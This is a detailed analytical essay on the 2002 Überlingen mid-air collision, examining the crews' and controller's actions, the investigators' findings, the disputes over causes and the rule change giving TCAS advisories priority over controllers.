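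At 21:35:02 the commander pulled the column back, and for a few seconds the descent stopped getting steeper. He may have been responding to the RA or to the copilot, although BFU thinks he was only adjusting a descent he had begun abruptly. The crew had been discussing the contradiction instead of acknowledging the controller's order, so at 21:35:03 he repeated it more emphatically. While the controller was speaking, the navigator remarked that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them. The repeated order ended the discussion. The instructor acknowledged it at once, and the commander pushed the column forward again, soon descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute.

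Nobody in the Tupolev knew that the Boeing's crew had an RA to descend. Anyone who knew that TCAS coordinates its advisories could have inferred it, but the BFU could not determine whether the instructor understood this.

In the Boeing, the commander was alone at the controls when the RA sounded. He switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and was descending at 1,500 feet per minute some ten seconds later. He had a headset on and could have heard the order to the Tupolev, but the RA came in the last second of that transmission, and BFU thinks it took up all his attention. The copilot had hurried back after the TA, and at 21:35:05 he said, "Traffic right there." He had his headset on about five seconds later, but had probably missed both orders by then. When TCAS called for a faster descent, he repeated "increase", and the commander soon increased the descent to about 2,600 feet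 per minute.

The crew also had to tell the controller that they were following an RA, but from 21:35:03 the frequency was busy with the second order, the acknowledgement and the traffic information. As soon as it was free, both pilots began to speak at once, which made the start of the message unintelligible. The rest coincided with a call from the Airbus on the other frequency. In their hurry, the pilots also used the wrong flight number, "Dilmun six hundred" instead of Dilmun 611.

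### What the controller could see

The controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. When he told the Tupolev's crew at about 21:35:13 that the other aircraft was "now at 360", the Boeing had already descended to about flight level 356. The latest update, at 21:35:12, showed it at 359. That 100-foot difference was within the normal tolerance for level flight, so it gave him little reason to suspect a descent.

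The next image, at 21:35:24, showed the Boeing descending, but the controller had already moved to the other workstation. He had seen on the first screen that the Tupolev was descending as ordered, and because the Boeing appeared to be level, he believed the danger was over. The Airbus crew had also called him twice by then. The Boeing and the Tupolev were visible on his new screen too, but he was concentrating on the Airbus.

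The BFU report gives two different times at which the controller could first have detected the descent, 21:35:24 in one chapter, for the reason above, and 21:35:12 in another. The difference matters little, because the investigators doubted that even at the earlier time he could have devised and transmitted an instruction that would reliably have prevented the collision. He would have had 20 seconds, and would first have had to work out why an aircraft was descending without his instruction.

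### What the pilots could see

Both crews saw the other aircraft's lights before the collision. Visibility was at least 10 kilometres, and the Tupolev's commander had spotted the Boeing from about 20 kilometres away. But neither crew could judge by eye whether they would collide.

They were approaching each other very fast. Radar data put the Boeing's ground speed at 506 knots and the Tupolev's at 489. Since their tracks crossed at right angles, the closing speed was

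√(506² + 489²) ≈ 704 knots.

Calculations from other recordings gave closing speeds between 702 and 718 knots. At 710 knots, the aircraft got about 365 metres closer every second.

On a collision course, another aircraft grows very little in the windscreen until the last few seconds. If *s* is its visible width, *v* the closing speed and *t* the time left, the angle it covers is roughly

angle = *s*/(*vt*).

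BFU's figures correspond to a visible width of about 30 metres for the Boeing. When the commander first saw it, 56 seconds before the collision, it covered 1.5 milliradians, about a sixth of the width of a full moon. At the time of the first RAs, 20 seconds later, it covered 2.3 milliradians. Eight seconds before the collision it covered 10.4 milliradians, slightly more than a full moon. The angle doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it took 28 seconds to double after the first sighting, but only two seconds to double from four seconds before impact. In the dark the pilots mostly saw points of light, which made any change in size even harder to detect.

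The Tupolev's crew also could not rely on sideways movement to judge the danger. An aircraft on a collision course stays at nearly the same angle, while one that will pass safely in front or behind drifts across the windscreen. A pilot can easily mistake a light that hardly moves for one that poses no threat. In the last minute, the Boeing stayed between about 30 and 46 degrees to the left of the Tupolev's nose, and the angle changed partly because the Tupolev itself was turning.

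Height mattered most, because both crews were trying to avoid the collision vertically, but it was also the hardest thing to judge. The moon had not risen and cloud hid the ground, so the crews had no visual reference for height. Twenty-two seconds before the collision, the aircraft were about 8 kilometres apart, and at that distance a height difference of 100 feet amounts to an angle of about a fifth of a degree. The colours of the other aircraft's position lights could show each crew which side was facing them, but not whether the aircraft was descending.

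The controller had mistakenly told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead and to the right, so the instructor searched there and found nothing. Nine seconds before the collision, he asked where the other aircraft was. "Here, on the left," said the copilot, who had kept it in sight.

### The collision and its aftermath

A second later TCAS issued "Increase climb" in the Tupolev, 14 seconds after the Boeing's unit had strengthened its RA. The copilot objected again: "It says 'climb'!" This time nobody answered him, and the Tupolev continued down at about 1,800 feet per minute. TCAS did not reverse either RA, because the encounter did not meet the system's conditions for a reversal.

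Five seconds before the collision, at 35,100 feet, the Tupolev's commander began to pull back the control column. The BFU thinks he may have been starting to level off at flight level 350, as the controller had ordered, but he pulled too late and too gently to do so. According to a Swiss statement appended to the investigation report, the aircraft was still descending at about 1,900 feet per minute when it passed through 35,000 feet.

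In the Boeing, the copilot said "descend" and then "descend hard". Two seconds before the collision, the commander pushed his control column fully forward. In the last second, the Tupolev's commander pulled his column back abruptly, and someone pushed the thrust levers fully forward. By then the crews could see the danger, but neither aircraft could change its path quickly enough. Both aircraft had descended more than 1,000 feet since the first RAs, staying at nearly the same height as each other.

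The Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev's left wing and then its fuselage. The Tupolev broke up in the air. The Boeing lost about 80% of the fin, became uncontrollable and crashed into a forest about 7 kilometres away. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. Most of the Tupolev's passengers were schoolchildren from Ufa, in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan.

When the controller turned back to the two aircraft, the Tupolev's symbol had turned red because the radar had lost the aircraft's signal. He called its crew at 21:36:01, 21:36:23 and 21:37:17.

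On 24 February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision stabbed the controller, Peter Nielsen, to death at Nielsen's home near Zurich. A Swiss court convicted the killer in 2005, and he was released in 2007. When BFU published its final report in May 2004, Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

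In 2006 a court in Konstanz held the German state liable for damages, ruling that it had never validly delegated control of the airspace to Switzerland. In 2007 a Swiss court acquitted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and convicted four others, giving three of them suspended prison sentences and fining the fourth.

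## What caused the collision

The courts dealt with liability and guilt. The BFU had a different task, because German law limits its investigations to preventing further accidents and excludes blame. Its report still names causes, and Russia, Switzerland and Bahrain each disputed them. They disagreed partly about facts, but "cause" can also mean three different things:

- A necessary condition is anything without which the collision would not have happened. To test for one, imagine it away, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether the aircraft still collide.
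- A departure from a rule is something a person did, or failed to do, against the rules in force.
- A fault in the organisation is a lasting weakness in staffing, training or procedures that makes mistakes more likely or harder to catch.

The collision would not have happened without the Boeing's descent, but its crew broke no rule by descending. Leaving one controller alone at night was an organisational fault, but a second controller might not have noticed the conflict in time.

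### The BFU's five causes

The BFU names two immediate causes:

- The controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were about to lose separation, and he ordered the Tupolev to descend when it was too late to preserve it.
- The Tupolev's crew followed his order and kept descending after TCAS had told them to climb.

It adds three systemic causes:

- The aviation world had not integrated TCAS properly. The rules and instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete, inconsistent and partly contradictory.
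- Skyguide's management did not ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night.
- For years, management had tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

Both immediate causes were departures from rules. The controller's was clear-cut, because his job was to keep the aircraft separated, while the Tupolev crew's was less so. Their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against an RA, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to "Climb, climb" under recommendations. The crew broke the prohibition, but these other passages had made it hard to recognise as absolute.

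The BFU suggests three possible reasons why the instructor decided to keep descending. He may have trusted air traffic control too much to question it, doubted that an RA entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advisory. The investigators could not tell which of these applied, or whether all did, but they think the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

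The pilots' experience had done little to prepare them for the choice. They had taken a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS and told investigators that they had never encountered a TCAS event in flight. In the first half of 2002, the commander had made only twelve flights abroad in aircraft with TCAS, and the instructor four. When the copilot pointed out the RA, he was also contradicting the instructor, who was the airline's chief pilot.

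The BFU recommended clearer rules on RAs, simulator training, and equipment that automatically reports RAs to controllers. It also recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers on duty at all times, plus another for approaches to Friedrichshafen unless a different unit handled those approaches. It wanted a visible warning when the conflict alert is unavailable, and an audible alert that sounds until a controller acknowledges it. According to FlightGlobal, by the time the report came out, Skyguide was using three controllers for the work that one did on the night of the collision.

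### What Russia and Switzerland disputed

The BFU printed the three states' objections without comment in an appendix to its report. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the RA because "by that time" they were at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above at flight level 360.

The timing does not support this explanation of the original decision. When the RA sounded, the Tupolev had barely left flight level 360. It passed 35,100 feet five seconds before the collision, descending at roughly 1,900 feet per minute, so it would have passed 35,500 feet about 18 seconds before the collision. By then the crew had already been disregarding the RA for about 18 seconds.

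The Russian argument does help explain why the crew did not change their minds later. They would have had to climb towards the level where the controller had just reported the other aircraft, without knowing that it had left that level. But a climb was probably still possible. If the crew had decided to obey TCAS with 18 seconds left, the standard pilot response would have put the Tupolev more than 500 feet above the collision point. This assumes that the Boeing kept descending and that the Tupolev, whose crew had reduced thrust, could manage the climb.

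Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision, because they were on the same frequency and heard three instructions to the Tupolev to descend. The transcript contains two such instructions, followed by the traffic information. The copilot was away from his headset, so only the commander, who was flying the descent alone, could have heard the second instruction and the Tupolev crew's acknowledgement.

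If the Boeing's pilot had stopped descending then, the aircraft would have missed each other. But he would first have had to work out that the order was meant for the aircraft on his display, and that its crew were disobeying their own RA. He would then have had to disregard his own RA, which his airline's manual allowed only if he had positively identified the other aircraft and it was absolutely clear that he did not need to deviate from his path. Disregarding an RA because the other crew seem to be disobeying theirs would be dangerous as a general practice. If the Boeing's crew had climbed because they expected the Tupolev to keep descending, and the Tupolev's crew had then decided to obey TCAS, both aircraft would have been climbing.

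The Russian statement more usefully points out that the controller gave the Boeing no instructions. He dealt with the conflict by moving one aircraft and assumed that the other would stay level.

Switzerland, whose controllers the BFU had criticised, wanted to add a third immediate cause: the Tupolev's descent through its assigned level, flight level 350, at about 1,900 feet per minute. The descent did depart from an instruction, and the collision may not have happened without it. The aircraft collided 110 feet below flight level 350, and only the Boeing's tail fin touched the Tupolev, so the Boeing would probably have passed underneath if the Tupolev had levelled off as ordered.

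That would have been luck, however, because the Boeing was descending at about 2,600 feet per minute and covered 110 feet in two and a half seconds. If its pilot had responded to TCAS a few seconds more slowly, levelling off at exactly flight level 350 could have put the Tupolev in the Boeing's path.

### Faults in the organisation

Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, objected to the emphasis of the conclusions. It agreed with most of the BFU's findings but thought readers could infer that individuals were to blame for their failures, when "the environment in which they were placed conspired against them". For example, the conclusions noted that the controllers had not read the written instructions about the night's technical work. Bahrain asked why managers who knew what the work involved had not briefed everyone or kept two controllers at their workstations.

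Bahrain also faulted the Tupolev's crew, who had seen the other aircraft on their display well before the first alert but had not developed a shared understanding of the danger. It pointed out that the conclusions left out this failure of teamwork. If the crew had asked the controller about the Boeing when they first noticed it, they might have alerted him about half a minute before the last moment he could have preserved separation.

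Skyguide had written conditions for letting a controller work alone, which the appendices to the BFU report reproduce. The radar, communication and flight-plan systems had to be working, the visual conflict alert had to be on, and a supervisor had to monitor the traffic. The controller also had to be able to call on a colleague. None of these conditions was met on the night of the collision, although traffic was light and an assistant was present. The conditions applied only to daytime work, so no written rules covered a single controller at night.

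Skyguide had also received warnings. In May 2001 the same controller, again working alone, had misjudged the separation needed for one aircraft to cross another's altitude. The BFU considered this an isolated error in an otherwise clean record. Skyguide discussed it with him for 30 minutes, without documenting the discussion, and added a distance scale to its radar screens. The scale was one of the features missing in fallback mode on the night of the collision, when he was working with two screens set to different ranges.

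Chris Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* tried to match each of the BFU's 19 recommendations to the five causes and found two that matched none, one about planning maintenance work and the other about rerouting telephone calls when the main system is off. To Johnson, this suggested that an earlier organisational cause was missing, namely that nobody had properly assessed the risks of the night's technical work.

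Skyguide's safety policy, adopted in October 2001, required the company to assess changes to its systems. Staff shortages had delayed the department it was setting up to do this, and nobody told its risk manager about the work. Johnson traces several of the night's problems to this omission, including the unannounced loss of the telephone lines and the controller not knowing about the extra staff. Concerns about controllers working alone had come up after two earlier near misses, but Zurich had replied that the practice was common elsewhere and had not carried out a thorough risk assessment.

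The controllers in Karlsruhe first tried to telephone 116 seconds before the collision, which was 13 seconds before the last moment when an ordinary descent would have preserved separation. Even if the call had been answered, it would probably have been too late to preserve full separation, but the Tupolev could have begun to descend well before either aircraft received an RA.

The earlier links in the chain are less certain. Johnson marks some of them as assumptions in his diagrams and accepts that no experiment can show whether a risk assessment would have found the danger. Managers might have considered the radar and the telephones separately and judged each loss acceptable. He therefore recommends assessing the combined effect of taking several systems out of service, and using the assessment to compare ways of doing the work. For example, the managers could have considered doing it in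 stages instead of disrupting so many systems on one night.

Johnson also doubts that minimum staffing levels are enough. Overstaffing can make people bored and complacent, so he would match staffing to the most demanding situation managers can reasonably foresee. He considers these lessons arguably more important for long-term safety than the much-discussed conflict between TCAS and the controller.

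### Whether TCAS was a cause

None of the BFU's five causes is a malfunction of TCAS, and after the accident many people commented that the system had worked perfectly. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, objected to this. Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, argues that using TCAS was itself a necessary causal factor. His argument runs as follows:

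1. The Boeing's commander descended because he was following an RA.
2. Without the RA he would not have descended, because his clearance was to stay at flight level 360.
3. If the Boeing had not descended, the aircraft would not have collided.
4. The descent was entirely part of the procedure for using TCAS, with nothing else contributing to it.
5. By steps 2 and 3, the descent was a necessary causal factor in the collision.
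6. Therefore the use of TCAS was a necessary causal factor in the collision.

In the third step of his argument, Ladkin puts the collision just over 600 feet below flight level 360, so the Tupolev would have passed about 600 feet beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. His collision height is wrong, because the Boeing's flight recorder gave an altitude of 34,890 feet, 1,110 feet below flight level 360. The correction strengthens his argument, since the aircraft would have missed by nearly twice as much. If the Tupolev had levelled off at flight level 350 as ordered, the gap would still have been 1,000 feet.

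The argument therefore holds if only the Boeing had had no RA. The case where neither aircraft had TCAS is harder to judge, because it depends on what made the controller look back at them. If a radio call prompted by the first TCAS alerts drew his attention, as Johnson suspected, then without TCAS he might not have given his order in time, and the aircraft would have stayed on a collision course at the same level. If he noticed the conflict by himself, which fits the transcript better, the Tupolev would still have descended, probably with less hesitation.

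By the same test, the controller's order was also a necessary condition. EUROCONTROL specialists simulated the encounter with three sets of data and found that the original RAs would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU believes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed its RAs without the controller's order. The order came too late to preserve separation, but either the order or TCAS alone would have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the order and the other followed TCAS.

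Ladkin's conclusion is correct but limited, because a single accident cannot show whether crews are safer with TCAS or without it. Überlingen was probably one of the encounters that TCAS makes worse, and the risk ratio already includes the added risk from such encounters.

Ladkin's argument shows that people who said the system had worked meant its electronic units, which followed their design, as the BFU found. But the units cannot move an aircraft, so Ladkin counts the two crews as parts of the collision avoidance system. One crew did not act as the design required. A designer who accepts this view has to plan for a crew that disobeys. Ladkin wanted TCAS to reverse its advisories in more situations, including when two aircraft keep converging at nearly the same height.

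### The supposed third aircraft

Ladkin also argues that the controller's mistaken "2 o'clock" report could have led the Tupolev's crew to believe there were two other aircraft, since they had already seen one on their left. The second would have been invisible to them and missing from their TCAS display.

Ladkin (2002), in *Technical Note RVS-Occ-02-02*, raised this possibility within two months of the accident and considered it important "whether or not this actually happened". In 2004 he developed it using what he calls a rational cognitive state, which includes everything a person has been told or could correctly infer, ignoring limits of attention and memory. An ideal commander would reason that the controller had ordered a descent because of an unseen aircraft at his own level or above. Climbing might take him into that aircraft, while descending would take him towards the one on the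 left, which he could see and might hope to avoid. Disobeying the RA to climb could therefore be reasonable.

The controller's mistake about the other aircraft's position cannot have caused the crew's decision to descend. He gave the wrong position some 17 seconds after the RA, when they were already descending and had acknowledged his second order. Neither order had included a position.

It might have discouraged them from reversing that decision in the last 19 seconds, during which TCAS issued an advisory to increase their climb. The BFU accepts that the wrong position confused the crew and led the instructor to search in the wrong direction, but it never suggests that he believed there was a third aircraft. Nobody mentions one in the transcript of the last minute. When the instructor asked "where is it?", the copilot pointed him to the aircraft on the left, which fits a search for one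 aircraft in the wrong place better than a belief that there were two.

Ladkin's 2004 paper is inconsistent about how much he claims, and only the later, weaker version is tenable. Early in the paper, he writes that the mistake caused the commander to believe there was a three-aircraft conflict, and cites the BFU for this. Later he stresses that his analysis is only theory and that he does not suggest the crew actually reasoned this way.

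The argument is incomplete even as theory. Ladkin himself notes that aircraft at these levels carry transponders and that controllers often make this kind of mistake. An ideal reasoner who saw one aircraft on the left, and only that one on the TCAS display, should have thought it much more likely that the controller had confused left and right than that a second aircraft was flying there undetected.

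A controller may know about an aircraft that TCAS cannot detect, perhaps because its transponder has failed. A crew who hear an order contradicting their RA cannot tell whether the controller is responding to such an aircraft. In a letter to Flight International, Ladkin argued that a controller's information can therefore change the problem a crew have to solve, even if the designers of TCAS assume that controllers no longer matter once an RA has sounded.

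The controller at Überlingen didn't know that either crew had an RA when he repeated his order. Ladkin and the BFU both suggested automatically reporting RAs to controllers as one solution. Johnson thought this would not be enough, because a controller who can see an RA still doesn't know whether the crew are following it. He recommended keeping the radio frequency clear, whenever possible, until every crew involved has confirmed what they are doing.

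## Whose instruction a crew must follow

The Tupolev's crew had two opposite instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them. The obvious remedy is to decide whether TCAS or the controller has authority, but that word covers four separate matters:

- Precedence: which instruction a crew must follow when two conflict.
- Discretion: who may depart from that instruction, and on what grounds.
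- Responsibility: who answers for keeping the aircraft separated.
- Knowledge: who knows which instruction each crew is following.

Under the ICAO procedures that the BFU reproduces, a controller in 2002 stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft from others nearby as soon as its crew left their clearance to follow an RA, but had to stop giving that crew instructions only when they reported the manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew responded about two seconds after their RA and reported it 21 seconds later. On a literal reading, the Zurich controller was not responsible for separating the two aircraft during those 21 seconds, had no way of knowing this, and could still instruct either crew. Even a prompt report would have barred him from instructing only the Boeing's crew, because the rule covered only the aircraft whose pilot had reported an RA.

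### The rules in July 2002

Pilots could find very different guidance on RAs, depending on which text they read:

- Annex 2, ICAO's rules of the air, allowed a commander to depart from the right-of-way rules because of an RA. It left the commander responsible for whatever action would best avert a collision, and did not require pilots to follow the RA.
- PANS-OPS, ICAO's procedures for pilots, described TCAS as an aid. Nothing in it was to stop pilots "exercising their best judgement and full authority", and it did not cover an RA that contradicted a controller.
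- An FAA circular of October 2001 advised pilots to follow an RA immediately, unless this would endanger the flight or they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep clear of it. A crew who did not respond took on responsibility for the outcome.
- The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the device a "backup" to air traffic control and to see and avoid. It also instructed pilots to follow an RA without delay unless they invoked their emergency authority.
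- The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision, and prohibited manoeuvres against an RA.

ICAO had already answered this question in its 1997 training objectives, which covered simultaneous conflicting instructions and concluded that "the pilot should follow the RA". It sent them out again after the collision (ICAO, 2002). A technical annex also contained a warning against manoeuvring in the direction opposite to the RA. The BFU thought this warning belonged in Annex 2 or PANS-OPS, where pilots were more likely to find it.

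The FAA circular had no legal force for either aircraft, but the Boeing's operator had based its training on it. The Tupolev's crew had trained with the manufacturer's guide, in which "backup" could mean either a spare, for use when the main system is unavailable, or a second line of defence that takes over when the first has failed. The guide required pilots to follow an RA that conflicted with a clearance, so Flight International went too far in reporting that it put controllers' instructions ahead of an RA. However, a reader who stopped at "backup" could easily have got that impression.

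The Tupolev's manual called for crews to carry out all the controller's instructions correctly, but it also banned manoeuvres against a resolution advisory (RA), and obeying the order to descend meant breaking that ban.

Read strictly, the prohibition should have taken precedence because, unlike the ranking of methods by importance, it left no room for exceptions. The BFU also prints the Russian sentence, which translated more literally forbids crews to carry out commands opposite to those the system issues. A controller's order to descend during a "Climb" RA is such a command. But the crew had only seconds to work this out, and another passage supported following the controller. It described TCAS as a help when the crew had no contact with air traffic control, and this crew did have contact.

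Older rules also covered converging aircraft. Under the right-of-way rules in force over Germany, the Boeing had to give way because the Tupolev was on its right, and the Tupolev had to keep its heading and speed. A Russian rule for aircraft converging at the same level required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left to descend, and one who saw it on the right to climb. That rule did not apply over Germany, but it would have required the Tupolev to descend, and Ladkin suggests that its crew may have descended partly out of habit.

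Ladkin also argues that, given the exceptions in the crew's procedures, a descent was the only choice consistent with all of them. He relies on German guidance that let pilots disregard an RA if they had visually identified the other aircraft and decided that they did not need to change their path. As he notes, the same guidance ruled out a manoeuvre opposite to the RA, so the exception would at most have allowed the crew to stay level. His list of texts also includes the Tupolev manual's ranking but omits its prohibition.

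### The near-collision over Yaizu

Two Japan Airlines crews had faced almost the same conflict seventeen months before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 carrying 427 people was climbing out of Tokyo, and a DC-10 carrying 250 was cruising towards it at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller and the supervisor had both forgotten about the DC-10, according to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission. When a conflict alert appeared, the trainee meant to order the DC-10 down to 35,000 feet, but confused the two flights and gave the order to the 747.

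The 747's crew had reached about 37,000 feet and began to descend. TCAS then advised them to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, as the controller had ordered, and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The two aircraft were flights 907 and 958, but when the controllers tried to correct the situation, they addressed one descent instruction to flight 957, which did not exist.

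The aircraft met in daylight at about 35,600 feet, near the coastal city of Yaizu, and the pilots could see each other. FlightGlobal reported that the DC-10's pilot reversed his descent, the 747's pilot steepened his, and the aircraft missed each other by 10 metres. Other accounts put the gap at about 135 metres. The 747's violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 6.04a, which could not reverse an RA in this kind of encounter, according to a later safety bulletin.

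The main facts were public long before Überlingen. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described an interim report that found the 747's pilot had kept descending after his warning system prompted him to climb. The commission adopted its final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. It recommended that ICAO amend PANS-OPS to explicitly require pilots to follow RAs and to explain the danger of manoeuvring against them. It also wanted the procedures to specify when pilots should tell controllers they were departing from an instruction.

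### The change of November 2003

ICAO first wrote to its member states on 30 August 2002, asking them to act urgently to ensure that national and airline documents stressed the importance of following RAs, even against a controller's instructions. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for following the RA. A controller may not know about it and so may contradict it. And when both aircraft have coordinated RAs, a crew who manoeuvre opposite to theirs may fly into the aircraft they are trying to avoid.

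On 1 October 2002, in recommendation 18/2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow an RA even if a contrary instruction came before, during or after it, unless complying would be too dangerous. The word "before" was important because the Tupolev's crew had already begun to carry out the controller's order when the RA came.

ICAO's Council adopted a change to Annex 6, its standards for operating aircraft, in March 2003. From 27 November, airlines' operations manuals had to contain policy, procedures and training requirements for TCAS. The amended PANS-OPS also took effect that November, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004). Under ICAO's new wording, pilots who receive an RA must:

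1. follow it immediately, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aeroplane;
2. follow it "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre;
3. not manoeuvre in the opposite sense.

Notes to the text give stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings precedence over TCAS. They also warn that an aircraft the pilots can see may not be the one that caused the RA, and that what they see may mislead them, particularly at night.

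The BFU issued Recommendation 06/2004 with its final report the following May, after the main change had been made. It asked ICAO to make Annexes 2 and 6, the procedures and the guidance consistent with each other. It also proposed that pilots should never "maintain a vertical rate in the opposite sense" to an RA. A ban only on contrary manoeuvres could lead a crew to think they were allowed to finish a descent they had already begun, although the duty to follow the RA should rule that out.

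National authorities have adopted the ICAO wording in their own rules. Malaysia's CAAM, for example, reproduces it almost unchanged. The European rule, which *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* quotes, requires crews to follow an RA even when it conflicts with the "vertical element" of a controller's instruction. Since TCAS II never advises a turn, a crew can often follow an RA to climb while making a turn the controller has instructed.

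The rule for controllers has changed less. Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path, but should pass on information about other traffic. The controller becomes responsible for separation again after acknowledging that the crew have returned to their clearance, or after the crew acknowledge a new clearance while returning to the old one. These rules still depend on the controller knowing about the RA. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, warns them to expect aircraft to climb or descend without notice and pilots to report late, because pilots attend to flying before they use the radio.

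### The case for strict priority

The BFU's reasons for putting the RA first can be set out as an argument:

1. TCAS issues an RA only when the ordinary means of separation have failed.
2. The crew do not have time to consult anyone.
3. They have no better information than TCAS has.
4. TCAS protects two equipped aircraft by moving them in complementary directions, so each crew depend on the other's obedience.
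5. Crews must therefore follow an RA at once, whatever the controller has said.

Separation has not always failed when an RA is issued, since aircraft that are levelling off correctly can also receive one. The case for obeying RAs still holds, because a crew cannot tell in time which ones are necessary. Obeying an unnecessary "Level off" usually causes a small deviation and some extra work for the controller, whereas ignoring a necessary RA could destroy both aircraft.

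It is easier to show that a crew lacks time to ask the controller what to do. The controller's first order at Überlingen took almost eight seconds to transmit. If a crew took eight seconds to ask and the controller took another eight to answer, the crew would lose about 400 of the roughly 710 feet that a prompt climb or descent produces in the 35 seconds available. The controller would also need time to think, and the frequency would have to be free. At Überlingen it was mostly busy.

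The BFU accepts that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argues that they have "no better basis" for it than TCAS. At Überlingen, neither the pilots' eyes nor the controller's slower radar gave a better measure of height than TCAS. FlightGlobal reported on a "safety flash" that cited the slower radar updates as a reason to trust TCAS over a controller's traffic information, especially when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. But TCAS has better information only about the aircraft it is tracking. A controller may know about other traffic, and also knows which levels the crews are cleared to fly to.

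The strongest reason for a common rule is that each crew depends on the other. A pilot who ignores a stall warning endangers one aircraft, but a pilot who manoeuvres against a coordinated RA also endangers the people in the other aircraft, whose own RA relies on the two moving apart. The other crew cannot protect their aircraft just by following their RA. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew followed theirs and the aircraft still collided.

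### Four possible outcomes at Überlingen

The table compares what could have happened if each crew had followed either TCAS or the controller, with their horizontal paths unchanged. The gaps for a climbing Tupolev are estimates based on the standard pilot response and allow for TCAS weakening its advisories once the aircraft are 600 feet apart.

| | Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised | Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered |
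|---|---|---|
| **Boeing descends, as TCAS advised** | The Boeing passes at least about 600 feet below | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |
| **Boeing stays level, as its clearance required** | The Tupolev passes about 600 to 700 feet above | The Tupolev passes 1,000 to 1,100 feet below |

Only one of the four combinations ends in a collision. If the crews' choices had been reversed, with the Boeing staying level and the Tupolev climbing, the aircraft would have been safe, so it is not always fatal when one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller. But neither crew knew what the other would do.

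For the Tupolev's crew, climbing was safe whether the Boeing descended or stayed level, while descending was safe only if the Boeing stayed level. They could tell that following the RA to climb was the better choice without knowing what the Boeing's crew were doing, as long as they knew that TCAS would not send both aircraft the same way.

The Boeing's row supports strict priority less well, because staying level was safe in both columns and descending was safe in only one. But the table leaves out a third possibility, that the Tupolev's crew might have done nothing. If the Boeing had then stayed level too, the two aircraft would have met with a height difference of about 50 feet, whereas descending would have saved both. The Boeing's crew had to weigh the chance that the Tupolev would stay level against the chance that it would manoeuvre against its own RA. They had little reason to expect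 that manoeuvre unless they had taken in the controller's order to the Tupolev.

Either common rule would have prevented this collision, so the table alone does not show that TCAS should come first. The better reason to put TCAS first is that a crew can apply that rule without hearing what the other crew has been told. If controllers could override RAs, a crew following their own RA could not be sure whether a controller had just overridden the other crew's. The controller might also give an instruction too late or not at all, and would have to instruct both crews to be sure of replacing both coordinated advisories, but the controller at Überlingen instructed only one.

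EUROCONTROL (2007) describes an encounter in which the new rule worked. An Airbus A320 began to descend towards a Boeing 737, and the controller ordered the 737 to climb immediately. TCAS then advised the A320's crew to climb and the 737's crew to descend. Both crews followed their RAs, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally. If the 737's crew had obeyed the controller, both aircraft would have been climbing.

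### Conflicts between three aircraft

Ladkin opposed the BFU's recommendation partly because TCAS may not resolve every conflict among three aircraft. In his example, aircraft A and B are flying towards each other while C descends towards both. Suppose TCAS deals with A and B first, advising B to climb and A to descend. B is now climbing towards C, so TCAS advises B to climb faster and C to descend. A and C are then both descending, perhaps already very close together, and Ladkin could not determine how TCAS would separate them.

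Ladkin does not claim that this encounter must end in a collision. He had examined several arrangements of three aircraft and found that resolving the conflicts pair by pair worked for most of them. But other researchers had shown that such methods fail for some larger groups, and nobody had established where the failures begin. In his letter to Flight International, he concluded that "any mandatory manoeuvre must be known to work".

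Proof that TCAS resolves every three-aircraft conflict is too demanding a standard for choosing between the options a crew actually have, because nobody has proved this of controllers' orders or pilots' improvised manoeuvres either. The better rule is the one that leads to fewer collisions overall. An arrangement of aircraft that TCAS cannot resolve counts against strict priority for TCAS only to the extent that it occurs and that a controller or pilot would handle it better.

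An exception for such conflicts would also be hard to use. The crew would have to recognise within seconds that several aircraft were involved and that their own RA was wrong. Their display shows other traffic, but not the advice its crews have received. They might also miscount the aircraft. Ladkin suggests that the Zurich controller's wrong position report could have made the Tupolev's crew believe in a third aircraft. If it did, an exception for three-aircraft conflicts would have permitted them to continue the fatal descent, even though only two aircraft were involved. His objection is still a good reason to study and improve the logic, but it is weak grounds for asking crews to judge that logic in flight.

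### Traffic that only the controller knows about

The choice is harder when a controller orders a descent to avoid a higher aircraft that TCAS cannot detect, while TCAS advises a climb to avoid a different aircraft. The controller's order may then be right, because the TCAS advice does not account for the higher aircraft.

Such cases should be uncommon among airliners at cruising levels, where aircraft carry transponders. The controller's advantage is also limited, because if an aircraft's transponder has failed, the controller's radar may still show its position but no longer receives its altitude. The controller may know the altitude it was last assigned, or its crew may report one by radio, but the controller cannot be sure that the aircraft is still at that altitude.

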